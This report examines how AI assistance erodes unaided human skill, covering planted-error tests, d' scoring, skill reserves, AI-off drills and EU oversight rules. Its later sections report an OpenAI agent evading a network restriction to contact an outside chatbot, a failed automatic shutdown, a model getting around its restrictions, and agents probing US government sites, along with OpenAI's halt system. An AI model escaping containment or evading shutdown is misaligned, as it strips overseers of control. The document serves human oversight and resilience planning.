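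*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though news reports often call this a 17 percent drop. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, larger than any that Liu and colleagues found, but the sample was much smaller. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time on average.

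The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors. The Decoder reports that developers without AI ran into many more errors specific to Trio, and apparently learned its main ideas by fixing them. Developers miss that practice when an assistant writes correct code for them. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40. The developers chose their own approach, so this comparison is only suggestive.

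These developers had completed a task with Trio without learning it, rather than losing a skill they once had. A manager who saw only the finished code might well have believed they knew the library. For someone who has to check what an AI has written, never having learned a skill may be a more serious problem than losing it. Many of the hospital staff who struggled during computer outages had likewise never written a prescription by hand.

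Contests that prohibit AI could test unaided skill on a larger scale, because programmers can practise however they like but have to compete without AI. They are less suited to detecting a general decline. Contest ratings usually depend on how people do against one another, so they would hardly move if everyone got worse together. Organizers would have to reuse old problems, or others of known difficulty, to see a change.

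*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines how people build elite skills, mainly by looking at how they practise. It finds a difference in practice style between cohorts that is consistent with AI assistance, but it does not conclude that AI caused the difference. The difference comes from who is in each cohort rather than from established users taking up AI. The study relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for evidence that AI use lowers later unaided performance.

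### Four reasons for a drop

A fall in unaided performance can mean that people have lost a skill, never learned it, are trying less hard just after losing the tool, or are out of practice with the older tools they now have to use. Each cause would need a different remedy.

| Reason for the drop | Typical sign | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | People who once met the standard stay below it for days or weeks | Test the same people before they get AI and repeatedly after removing it, alongside a group that never had it |
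| Skill never learned | No earlier unaided result that met the standard | Train beginners with or without AI at random, then test all of them without it |
| Lower effort | Skipped items, rushed answers, quick recovery | Make the result matter, record time spent, and test again the next day |
| Unfamiliar tools | Good judgement but trouble operating the equipment | Allow practice with the older tools, then test again |

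Suppose a claims assessor judged 90 of 100 test claims correctly before her company adopted AI, and 75 when it removed the AI two years later. If she scores 90 again the next morning, after her manager explains that the result matters, the company has little to worry about. If she needs six weeks of practice to return to 90, the company has learned how long she takes to rebuild the skill. A colleague who joined after the AI arrived might also score 75 on the first day without it, but he may need the full training that she had years ago.

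The Polish study can rule out only some of these reasons. The doctors clearly had the skill at the start, and they used the same camera and screen on days without AI, so unfamiliar tools cannot explain the fall. The study cannot separate lost skill from lower effort, because the doctors never worked for a long stretch without AI. The Norwegian trial included such a stretch, but it had no group that worked without AI throughout.

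Unfamiliar tools are a bigger problem when AI has replaced a whole way of working. Lenharo describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. After losing the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. Some may have forgotten the accounting, while others may have understood it but forgotten the steps. An organization can fix the second problem with a good manual, so it is worth finding out which problem it has.

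### From minutes to years

Short experiments are best at showing what happens right after AI help is removed. Liu and colleagues tested people at that point and do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Their results are therefore relevant to the first hour of an AI outage, when staff may be tempted to wait for the system to come back instead of starting the work themselves.

Short online experiments are poor evidence about what several years of AI use does to a professional. They may exaggerate the loss of effort, because people doing fractions for a few dollars have much less reason to try than a doctor with a patient in front of her. They could also greatly underestimate the loss of skill, because a 15-minute experiment can't show how much someone forgets in two years.

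Shen and Tamkin's result carries over to the workplace more easily, because people often do learn a new tool by using it to finish a job. A company that lets AI do new junior staff's first tasks recreates the experiment's conditions. But the quiz came right after the tasks, whereas developers at work would go on using the library for months. In that time they might catch up, or they might keep delegating to AI and never need to catch up.

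*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with a basic AI tutor. Those with the tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor designed to support learning did less harm.

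### When people keep or gain skill

AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* covers a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. They did the task themselves, so they got all the practice as well as feedback.

Software that marks growths might help doctors in a similar way. A doctor who has overlooked a flat, pale adenoma sees the box appear around it and may recognise the next one unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could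 explain the result. In Japan, the good detectors' unaided work also improved after they had used AI, although three years of ordinary experience may have helped.

The order of work probably matters a lot. A doctor who searches before the software marks what she missed gets practice and a correction. If the software draws its box first, she may just wait for it instead of searching. An eye-tracking experiment that the Polish team cites found that doctors' eyes moved less when they had the software, which suggests that some do wait. A clinic could delay the boxes by a few seconds and see whether detection on AI-free days improves.

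Some losses may also be worth accepting. If AI does a task reliably, the time a doctor spends keeping up that skill could go to something the AI does badly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation without it. A hospital that records only the combined figure could see its results improve for years while its doctors get worse at detection without AI.

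## Measuring unaided skill with planted errors

The Polish clinics did not know how many growths their patients had, so they could not be sure whether the doctors had become worse or the patients had changed. A tester can remove this uncertainty with a *planted error*, a known mistake placed among cases already verified. She then knows the right answer to each case and can give the same people a comparable set a year later.

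Gan and Gan propose using such tests to find out how well staff check work without their usual software, how fast that ability fades, and how much of it an organization has to keep.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

In the model, an organization lets its staff's skill fade because a better checker leaves them fewer errors to find. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker works for about 33 periods on average and is then unavailable for about eight. The organization pays in full for every error it misses.

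| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails, staff do only a little better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6 percent.

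These figures are simulated, and the quick recovery in the last two columns depends on the assumption that new training starts to help after one period. If reviewers took four periods to train, detection would stay low for much longer.

The organization with the best checker is still better off on average. Over a long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker, but during interruptions it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. Requiring the organization with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails would raise its costs by about 15 percent. An organization that bears only part of the harm from errors keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, instead of the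 50 percent it would catch if it bore all of the harm.

The result fails if skill and software make each other more useful. For example, if a scanner produced warnings that only an expert could interpret, a better scanner might make experts more valuable. The result can also fail when the organization tolerates very few false alarms. If reviewers may wrongly flag no more than about 2 percent of good cases and the checker is weak, slightly more evidence from the software can bring many suspicious cases close to the point where an expert could justify flagging them.

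Another assumption of the model is that skilled people catch some errors while the checker is working. If their skill mattered only when the checker failed, improving the checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. An organization that found a cheap way to maintain skill, such as good simulations, could have both an excellent checker and capable staff.

### Turning planted errors into a score

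Suppose a company wants to know whether its analysts could check AI-written data analyses without the software that normally helps them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Specify the errors the analysts must catch, how quickly, and what information they would still have during an outage.
2. Collect 200 analyses that the analysts have not seen and that independent experts have verified. Plant one error in each of 100, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test.
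3. Mix them up and have each analyst judge them without the software.
4. Count the *hits*, which are planted errors the analyst flags, and the *false alarms*, which are clean cases she flags by mistake.
5. Repeat the test with the software on, using new cases, and score the software by itself on the same cases.

The company has to count false alarms because an analyst who flagged every case would catch every error. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called d' (pronounced "d prime"):

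d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, and z(5%) is −1.645. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers without the checker catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of clean cases, so their d' is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Someone who could not tell good cases from bad would have a d' of 0.

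Suppose two analysts each catch 25 of the 100 planted errors. The first wrongly flags five clean cases and has a d' of 0.97. The second wrongly flags only one and has a d' of 1.65, so she is about as good at telling the cases apart as the reviewers who caught half, but she wants more evidence before she flags a case. Her manager could ask her to flag cases more readily, while the first analyst probably needs training.

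Squared d' values from independent sources of evidence can be added. The reviewers' d' of 1.645 gives 2.71 when squared. People without the relevant training score 0.25 on this scale, so training and practice account for the other 2.46, which Gan and Gan call capability. With the checker on, the same reviewers catch 91.1 percent of errors and score 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25.

The checker should also score 6.25 by itself. If it does but adds only 4 to the reviewers' score, the reviewers may be relying on the same clues as the checker or deferring to it. Scoring the checker regularly on cases from current work can also reveal that it has become less accurate.

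The share of errors that reviewers must catch during an outage determines the d' they need. To catch 90 percent while flagging 5 percent of clean cases, they need a d' of 2.926, which requires a capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times what this organization has. With no extra skill, they could catch 78.9 percent of errors by flagging 20 percent of clean cases instead.

This could create a lot of extra work, though. If 10 of every 1,000 cases contained an error, the change would catch about three more of them but add almost 150 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

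### How early a test can show a loss

With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, chance shifts a reviewer's measured d' by about 0.25 in either direction. Gan and Gan point out that this is too much variation to detect one period's loss of skill, but they do not say how many periods of loss would be detectable. The calculation below is not theirs but uses their figures: a capability of 2.46 above a baseline of 0.25, a loss of 15 percent each period without practice, and a false-alarm rate that stays at 5 percent.

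It uses a standard formula for the variance of d', the square of its typical error, which Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection*, set out and test:

variance = H(1 − H) / (E × h²) + F(1 − F) / (C × f²)

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, E and C are the numbers of error cases and clean cases, and h and f are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). In the first test, the error cases contribute 0.016 and the clean cases 0.045. The total is about 0.060, and its square root is 0.25.

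Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases because the reviewer makes so few false alarms. If she happens to make three instead of five, her d' rises from 1.65 to 1.88, and with seven it falls to 1.48.

The standard error of the difference between two tests is the square root of the sum of their variances, or about 0.35. By the usual 5 percent standard, a difference counts as real if it is at least 1.96 times this standard error, because chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

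| Periods without practice | Capability left | True d' | Errors caught out of 100 | Expected fall, as a multiple of its typical error | Chance that the second test shows the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.65 | 50 | – | – |
| 1 | 85% | 1.53 | 45 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.24 | 34 | 1.17 | 21% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.96 | 25 | 1.95 | 50% |
| 9 | 23% | 0.91 | 23 | 2.10 | 56% |
| 17 | 6% | 0.64 | 16 | 2.82 | 81% |

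The expected fall becomes significant at the 5 percent level between the eighth and ninth periods, when the reviewer has lost about three-quarters of her capability. Even then, the test has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the loss. For an 80 percent chance, the organization would have to wait about 17 periods, by which time she would have lost almost all of her capability. If a period is a month, an annual test of this size would miss the loss more than a quarter of the time.

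The organization can do better by changing the test:

| Test | Periods until the expected fall reaches the 5 percent standard | Capability lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors, 100 clean cases | 8 to 9 | About 75% |
| 400 errors, 100 clean cases | 7 | 68% |
| 100 errors, 400 clean cases | 5 | 56% |
| 400 errors, 400 clean cases | 4 | 48% |
| Ten reviewers, each with 100 errors and 100 clean cases | 2 | 28% |
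| One reviewer compared with a fixed standard of 1.645 | 5 | 56% |

Adding 300 clean cases helps far more than adding 300 errors. Clean cases are also easier to prepare, since nobody has to invent a plausible mistake for each one. But at ten minutes a case, reviewing 200 cases takes about 33 hours and reviewing 500 takes about 83, so few employers would test every reviewer this thoroughly more than once or twice a year.

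Pooling the results of ten reviewers shows a loss of skill soonest, but only for the group as a whole. If eight had kept their skill and two had lost all of theirs, the average might look like a mild decline in everyone.

A fixed standard helps because the organization no longer has to allow for luck in an earlier test. It can also decide that missing a real loss of skill is worse than retraining someone unnecessarily. If it retrained anyone who scored below 1.4, it would needlessly retrain about one in six reviewers whose true d' was still 1.65, but it would catch about three-quarters of those who had gone four periods without practice. Comparing two tests would catch only a fifth of them. For most organizations, catching the rest would be worth a few days of unnecessary training.

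Testing more often helps less than making each test larger. If the organization ran the basic test every period and fitted a line through the scores, the expected decline would reach the 5 percent standard after six periods, when the reviewer would have judged 1,400 cases. With two tests of 800 cases each, it would reach that standard after four periods, though frequent testing might also give her useful practice.

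Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that the usual margin of error is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 cases of each kind, but that smaller tests give biased scores. If a reviewer makes no false alarms, her d' is infinite unless the tester adjusts the count, for example by recording half a false alarm. Miller simulated experiments comparing groups with identical skill, one judging 20 cases of each kind and the other 80. The group with fewer cases scored significantly higher in 8.8 percent of the experiments, when chance should have produced this in only 2.5 percent. An organization that shortens its test to save money could therefore mistake higher scores for an improvement in skill.

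### The drift rate

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple way to summarize such tests, the Human Cognitive Drift Rate. Testers would periodically withhold AI help, measure people's performance, and divide the change between two tests by the time between them. A negative rate means people are losing unaided skill, while zero or more means they are keeping or gaining it. So far they have tried the measure only in a computer simulation.

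In the calculation above, the reviewer's d' falls from 1.65 to 1.24 over four periods, a drift of −0.10 per period. But with 100 cases of each kind, the margin of error is about ±0.17, so the true drift could be between −0.27 and +0.07. About half of reviewers whose skill hasn't changed will show a negative drift by chance, so an organization should check the margin of error before acting on the sign of the drift.

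The drift rate can also slow while a reviewer is still losing skill. Losing 15 percent of capability lowers this reviewer's d' by 0.12 in the first period but by only 0.05 in the ninth. A manager might conclude that her skill had stabilized, even though it was still declining and little of it remained.

Gan and Gan would estimate how much skill survives from one test to the next by comparing each score with the previous one, allowing for practice and training in between. Luck distorts this comparison too, because people who score unusually well once tend to score lower next time, even if their skill has not changed. This makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. They suggest scoring the two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for luck in the other.

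In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) warns against another measure, the gap between performance with and without AI. Suppose a team's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while its unaided score falls from 80 to 70. The gap grows from 10 to 15, so a company that tracked only the gap could conclude that the AI was contributing more and miss that the team had become worse both with and without it.

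Heydari also points out that switching off the AI shows what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. This matters most for beginners. A trainee whose unaided d' rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in a year has a positive drift rate, but she might have reached 1.5 by doing the work herself. To find out, the organization would need a comparison group. Gan and Gan suggest giving a new checker to teams in random order, so that the teams still waiting can serve as that group.

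### How quickly people relearn

Heydari also recommends measuring how quickly lost performance returns, and at what cost. To measure the rebuild time, a company could give reviewers who fail a planted-error test a few hours of practice with corrections, test them on new cases, and repeat until they meet the standard.

A low score may also reflect low effort, because people may check less carefully once they find that the AI is usually right. To distinguish low effort from lost skill, Heydari suggests giving all reviewers the same cases, offering a randomly chosen group a reward for careful checking, and then repeating the test under conditions that give everyone a good reason to try.

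The company should test some new recruits in the same way, because a rebuild time measured on experts who are out of practice will be too optimistic once those experts have left.

### How large a reserve to keep

In Gan and Gan's example in the first section, the organization needs a capability of 1, loses 10 percent of that capability each period, and gets no help from new training until four periods after the failure. Its existing skill therefore has to cover the present decision and the next three, which requires a reserve of about 37 percent above the minimum.

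If it starts with exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it misses its requirement in three consecutive periods. To have 1 left at the end, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. It then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an organization needs. If trainees who started earlier will add 0.1 in each of the next three periods, they exactly replace the loss, and a starting capability of 1 is enough. The organization also needs a smaller reserve if manual checking during the outage keeps its staff in practice or if decisions can safely be postponed.

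An organization can use the same arithmetic to set the pass mark for a planted-error test. Suppose reviewers must always be able to catch half of all errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they lose 15 percent of their capability each period, and training takes four periods to help. To have the required capability of 2.46 at the end of the wait, they must start with 4.0, at which they would catch 66 percent of planted errors. If the organization set the pass mark at 50 percent, it would approve reviewers who were about to fall below the requirement.

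Slower training requires a much larger reserve. With the same 15 percent loss, a wait of four periods requires 1.63 times the minimum capability, and a wait of eight requires 3.12 times. Few organizations could maintain 3.12 times the minimum, so most would do better to shorten the training or arrange for outside experts.

Gan and Gan also suggest adapting the reactor operators' rules to checking work, with the detection target determining how much unaided practice people need.

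### Planted threats in airports

Airports already test screeners with planted errors on a large scale. Screeners could work for years without seeing a real bomb or gun in luggage, so software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these added images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

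In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The images came from a European airport where screeners had found 88 percent of the planted threats, and the sample deliberately included extra images in which the threat had been missed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 34 percent of images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those projected into bags.

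Some of the 88 percent may therefore reflect skill at spotting fakes. Errors planted in AI-written work could have the same problem, for example if the tester's sentence sounded different from those around it. Testers could reduce this problem by making harmless edits to the clean cases too.

Planting errors in live work also avoids a distortion that affects most separate tests. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Earlier research attributes this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, rather than being less able to tell targets from other items.

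A reviewer who catches half the errors in a test where half the cases are wrong may therefore catch far fewer at work, where perhaps one case in 100 is wrong. Her d' should carry over better than her hit rate. But measuring her hit rate directly at that error rate would take 10,000 cases to include 100 errors.

Planting targets does not necessarily improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them among mammograms gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

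### Easy tests and hidden tests

A test that nearly everyone passes cannot reveal a decline in skill until the decline is severe. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, criticize the tests taken by firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets came from the same gun. Examiners usually get 1 percent or fewer of the comparisons wrong, and the president of a major testing company has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

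In 2023, the company set a harder test. Three of its bullets came from a different gun than the sample but had similar markings. Examiners wrongly matched them to the sample in 19 percent of their answers. About half of the answers were "inconclusive".

Answers of "needs another look" can hide a loss of skill if the tester leaves them out of the score, because a reviewer who is losing confidence can then keep a perfect record by answering only the easy cases. Organizations should decide before the test how to count these answers, especially if nobody will be available to give a second opinion during an outage.

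Firearms examiners also know when they are taking these tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead hides mock cases in its examiners' normal work, making up about 5 percent of their output. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that staff from a separate department package the evidence like real police submissions and mark some bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see. They also have to keep the mock evidence out of a national firearms database. A company that planted errors in live work would need a reliable way to remove them before they reached a customer.

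The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 mock cases. But when the true answer was a match or a non-match, they answered "inconclusive" 40 percent of the time. The laboratory accepted that answer as satisfactory if the evidence was poor enough. The cases were spread over five and a half years and 11 examiners, an average of fewer than five each. Each case contained several comparisons, but that is still far too few to track one person's skill from year to year. An organization could use hidden cases to check whether people behave normally in its larger, announced tests.

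### Whether scores predict real work

Breast screening offers a rare comparison between test scores and later performance. In Australia, mammogram readers can take a test of 60 cases, about 20 of which contain cancer. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 41 readers with the change in how often they found cancer in real patients, from the two years before the test to the two years after.

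Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more at work, with a correlation of 0.69, but so did readers who wrongly flagged more healthy patients. The typical improver caught 92.5 percent of the test's cancers and wrongly flagged 33.5 percent of the healthy cases, compared with 85 and 17 percent for those who did not improve. These figures give a d' of roughly 1.9 and 2.0 respectively, so the two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy cases. A broader measure of that ability also did not predict who would improve.

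The improvers may just have been more willing to call patients back. An organization should therefore report hits and false alarms as well as d', because a reviewer with excellent judgement can still let errors through if she rarely flags anything. The study also measured improvement, not whether the best test-takers found the most cancers, and its readers chose to take the test. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of people who check AI's work.

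### What planted errors miss

A test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also find omissions harder to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong, so a test that plants only altered numbers could overstate their ability. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we cannot calculate d' for any of the systems.

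The test cases may also be too familiar. An automated checker can become unreliable because the work has changed, and the people who take over from it must then review the new kind of work. They may do badly at this even if they do well on last year's cases.

People with the same overall accuracy can catch different errors. In an illustration by Heydari, two learning histories both leave people with 68 percent unaided accuracy, but one leaves them better able to catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI will still do part of the work, the test should include plenty of errors that the AI tends to miss.

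The d' score also ignores speed, so testers should impose a realistic time limit or record how long each decision takes.

Finding a mistake is also easier than doing the work correctly. An analyst who notices that an AI has used the wrong statistical test may not be able to choose the right one, run it and explain the result to a client. A planted-error test can show whether people could still check the AI's work, but the organization has to have them do the work themselves to find out whether they could take it back.

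## Running an organization without its AI

A 2026 proposal would have chemical plants, hospitals and other critical organizations switch off their AI and let people do the work. Each would have to prove it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits.

### The 72-hour proposal

The proposal covers chemical plants in the most detail. AI there usually works on top of older control systems, recommending settings, predicting breakdowns and sorting alarms. Separate safety equipment that doesn't need AI brings the process to a safe state when pressure or temperature gets too high. A plant can therefore stop safely, but operators who have followed the AI's recommendations for years may not know how to keep the process running without them.

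After any of three kinds of event, staff would immediately switch the AI off or let it give only advice:

- The AI or its data fail. A sensor might stop working, or the AI's adjustments might make the process swing back and forth.
- The plant gets close to danger, for example because of a confirmed gas leak or a pressure near the shutdown level.
- Somebody distrusts the AI. An operator might see that its recommendations conflict with her own observations, or security staff might suspect tampering.

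Letting the AI keep giving advice seems unwise if someone could have tampered with it. An operator who is used to following its recommendations may keep following them, so the AI should be off.

The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut down the unit. Security staff would investigate but couldn't veto an urgent safety decision. TARGET2's operators had no such rules in 2020 and took nearly six hours to order the move to another region.

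The plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control and test it in a simulator or a controlled drill. For example, operators might have 30 minutes after losing the AI to get the process stable within its limits. The target would depend on the process, since some become dangerous much faster than others.

The AI would return in stages. Staff would first find the cause of the problem, check the data and models, and formally approve the restart. The AI would then run in the background or give advice while people kept control. Managers would watch whether operators could still correctly disagree with it. This stage would also be a useful test, because the plant could compare the AI's recommendation with the operator's decision in the same situation.

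Organizations rarely say in advance what would justify a restart. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a long literature review found no firm criteria for resuming AI work, except for the security of the models. The usual condition is that the risk has been reduced to "an acceptable level". The closest example in the post is a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a stricter standard for resuming than for stopping. Under such a rule, a plant might switch its AI off when the process swings by more than 5 percent and switch it back on only after a week of swings below 2 percent.

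The proposal's main example is a hypothetical distillation column. After running the column for three years, the AI starts recommending more aggressive settings. Alarms conflict, and security staff notice suspicious behaviour. Once the AI is off, the alarm list gets noisier and newer staff are unsure of the normal settings. One junior operator has learned to run the column without the AI only from training slides. The team expects to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer. This scenario is plausible, given what happened to pilots and hospital staff, but nobody has measured these effects in a real plant.

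The 72-hour figure is also just a round number. It covers several shift changes and lets a backlog build up, but some of the hospital outages described earlier lasted for weeks.

### Stopping, continuing and staying without AI

An organization that says it does not depend on its AI could mean that it can stop the AI, that its staff can continue the work at an acceptable standard and volume while the AI is off, or that it can do without the AI permanently, by hiring and training the people it would need or by moving the work to another system. Good evidence of the first is easy to mistake for evidence of the other two.

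OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of trying to stop an AI agent's training run. On 20 September 2026, the agent got around a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

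The company has since described a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the same system, and a Japanese report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains how it works. The software that produces the models' output checks whether each job still has permission to run, so a stop doesn't depend on a researcher having built one into her own program. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the result of each check.

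The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September, the alarm took up to 15 minutes and the automatic shutdown then failed. Those two problems caused almost all the delay before the run stopped for other reasons. A realistic drill would start timing when an agent first misbehaves.

Control Room also halts the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This makes stopping the models more reliable, but it adds another way for researchers to lose their AI without warning, so they need a fallback more.

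OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause is evidence that the company could stop this work, but little evidence of whether anyone could continue without AI. It affected only internal research, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models with tools, but staff could presumably still use weaker ones. When the company announced an earlier two-week pause in August, smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A test of manual capability could have engineers keep ChatGPT running for a day without help from any model.

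OpenAI always intended its time without its models to be temporary. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expects to pause again. A company can postpone research for eleven days, but one that gave up AI permanently would have to find someone else to do the work.

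### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law also concentrates on overseeing and stopping AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out how suppliers of high-risk AI systems must make human oversight possible. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, override the system and stop it safely. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

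The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If an organization has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

An organization may therefore have to switch off its AI at short notice, yet neither article requires its staff to be able to do the work afterwards. The articles also don't specify how or how often to test competence. Reactor operators, by contrast, have to pass a practical test every year. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on suppliers also neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause automation bias. An employer could plant errors to check whether its overseers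 still catch the AI's mistakes, but the Act does not require this.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Software that reviews insurance claims or writes code may not count as high-risk, in which case the articles would not cover it.

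### A thin record

There is very little public evidence about how organizations manage without their AI. Some have discussed it in tabletop exercises, but hardly any have published how much work their staff completed, or how well they did it, in an exercise with the AI switched off.

The record of AI outages in 2026 is no better. Companies that sell access to a model can report how long their service was down, but only their customers know what their staff did in the meantime, and those customers have published almost nothing about it. Palcuie's talk describes how Anthropic's engineers have to repair Claude without Claude's help, but there seem to be no published figures on how much longer this takes them.

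OpenAI withdrew an internal model that had got around its restrictions. Staff regained access weeks later, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. The withdrawal was a good opportunity to measure which tasks slowed down or stopped without the model, but OpenAI does not appear to have reported any measurements.

The best figures come from medicine, where the Norwegian doctors' detection rates did not change significantly after they lost their AI. But that software only marked possible growths, so losing it probably barely affected how many patients they could see. An AI that reads a claim, recommends a decision and drafts the letter does most of the job, so losing it would reduce a claims team's output much more.

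### An exercise for a claims team

Imagine a home insurer with 20 assessors who settle 1,000 claims a day with AI. All the figures in this example are invented.

The insurer first decides to switch off the model that reads and sorts claims, the model that recommends decisions, and the assistant that drafts letters. It leaves the claims database and payment system on, because losing those would be a different emergency.

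Some of the insurer's AI is harder to find. The search box in the document store may rely on a language model, and so may the telephone transcripts or the outside firm that sorts the post. Engineers can block every known AI service for an hour on a quiet morning beforehand and write down what stops working. They should also ask suppliers what AI they use, since blocking services on the insurer's network won't reveal AI that runs elsewhere. Staff who normally look up procedures by asking a chatbot will need another copy of them.

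Staff may also use AI on their own phones, which the insurer can't block. Suppose an assessor can settle 15 claims a day by hand, but two of the 20 secretly use a chatbot and settle 40 each. The team would settle 350 claims instead of 300, and the insurer would overestimate its manual capability by a sixth. The insurer should state the rule against using AI clearly, explain why it matters, and ask everyone anonymously afterwards whether they followed it. Punishing people who admit to using AI would make staff less honest the next time they are asked.

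Staff should know the rules of the exercise and the three-month period in which it will happen, but not the day. It shouldn't begin with an announcement that the AI is down. The organizers could mix old claims with wrong recommendations attached into the morning's work, and see who notices and whether they know they may switch the AI off. Many of the nurses in the German simulation didn't notice that anything was wrong. The organizers would have to make sure that none of the old claims led to a payment or a letter.

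The exercise could run in two parts. Four assessors would first work without AI for a week, which would show whether they speed up with practice or tire. Later the whole team would work without it for a day, which would show whether everybody has to wait for the same experienced colleague. If both parts go well, the whole team can try three days. The insurer should use the claims that actually arrive, including on busy days, because a manager who picks easy ones will learn very little.

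The insurer should set the pass mark beforehand, based on what its customers need. Suppose 150 claims a day are urgent, for example because a family can't live in its house, and another 100 have a legal deadline. The team passes if it settles all 250 on time and makes no more mistakes than it does with AI. Experienced colleagues can check a sample of the decisions afterwards. Planting errors would also help, if there are enough cases to measure d' reliably.

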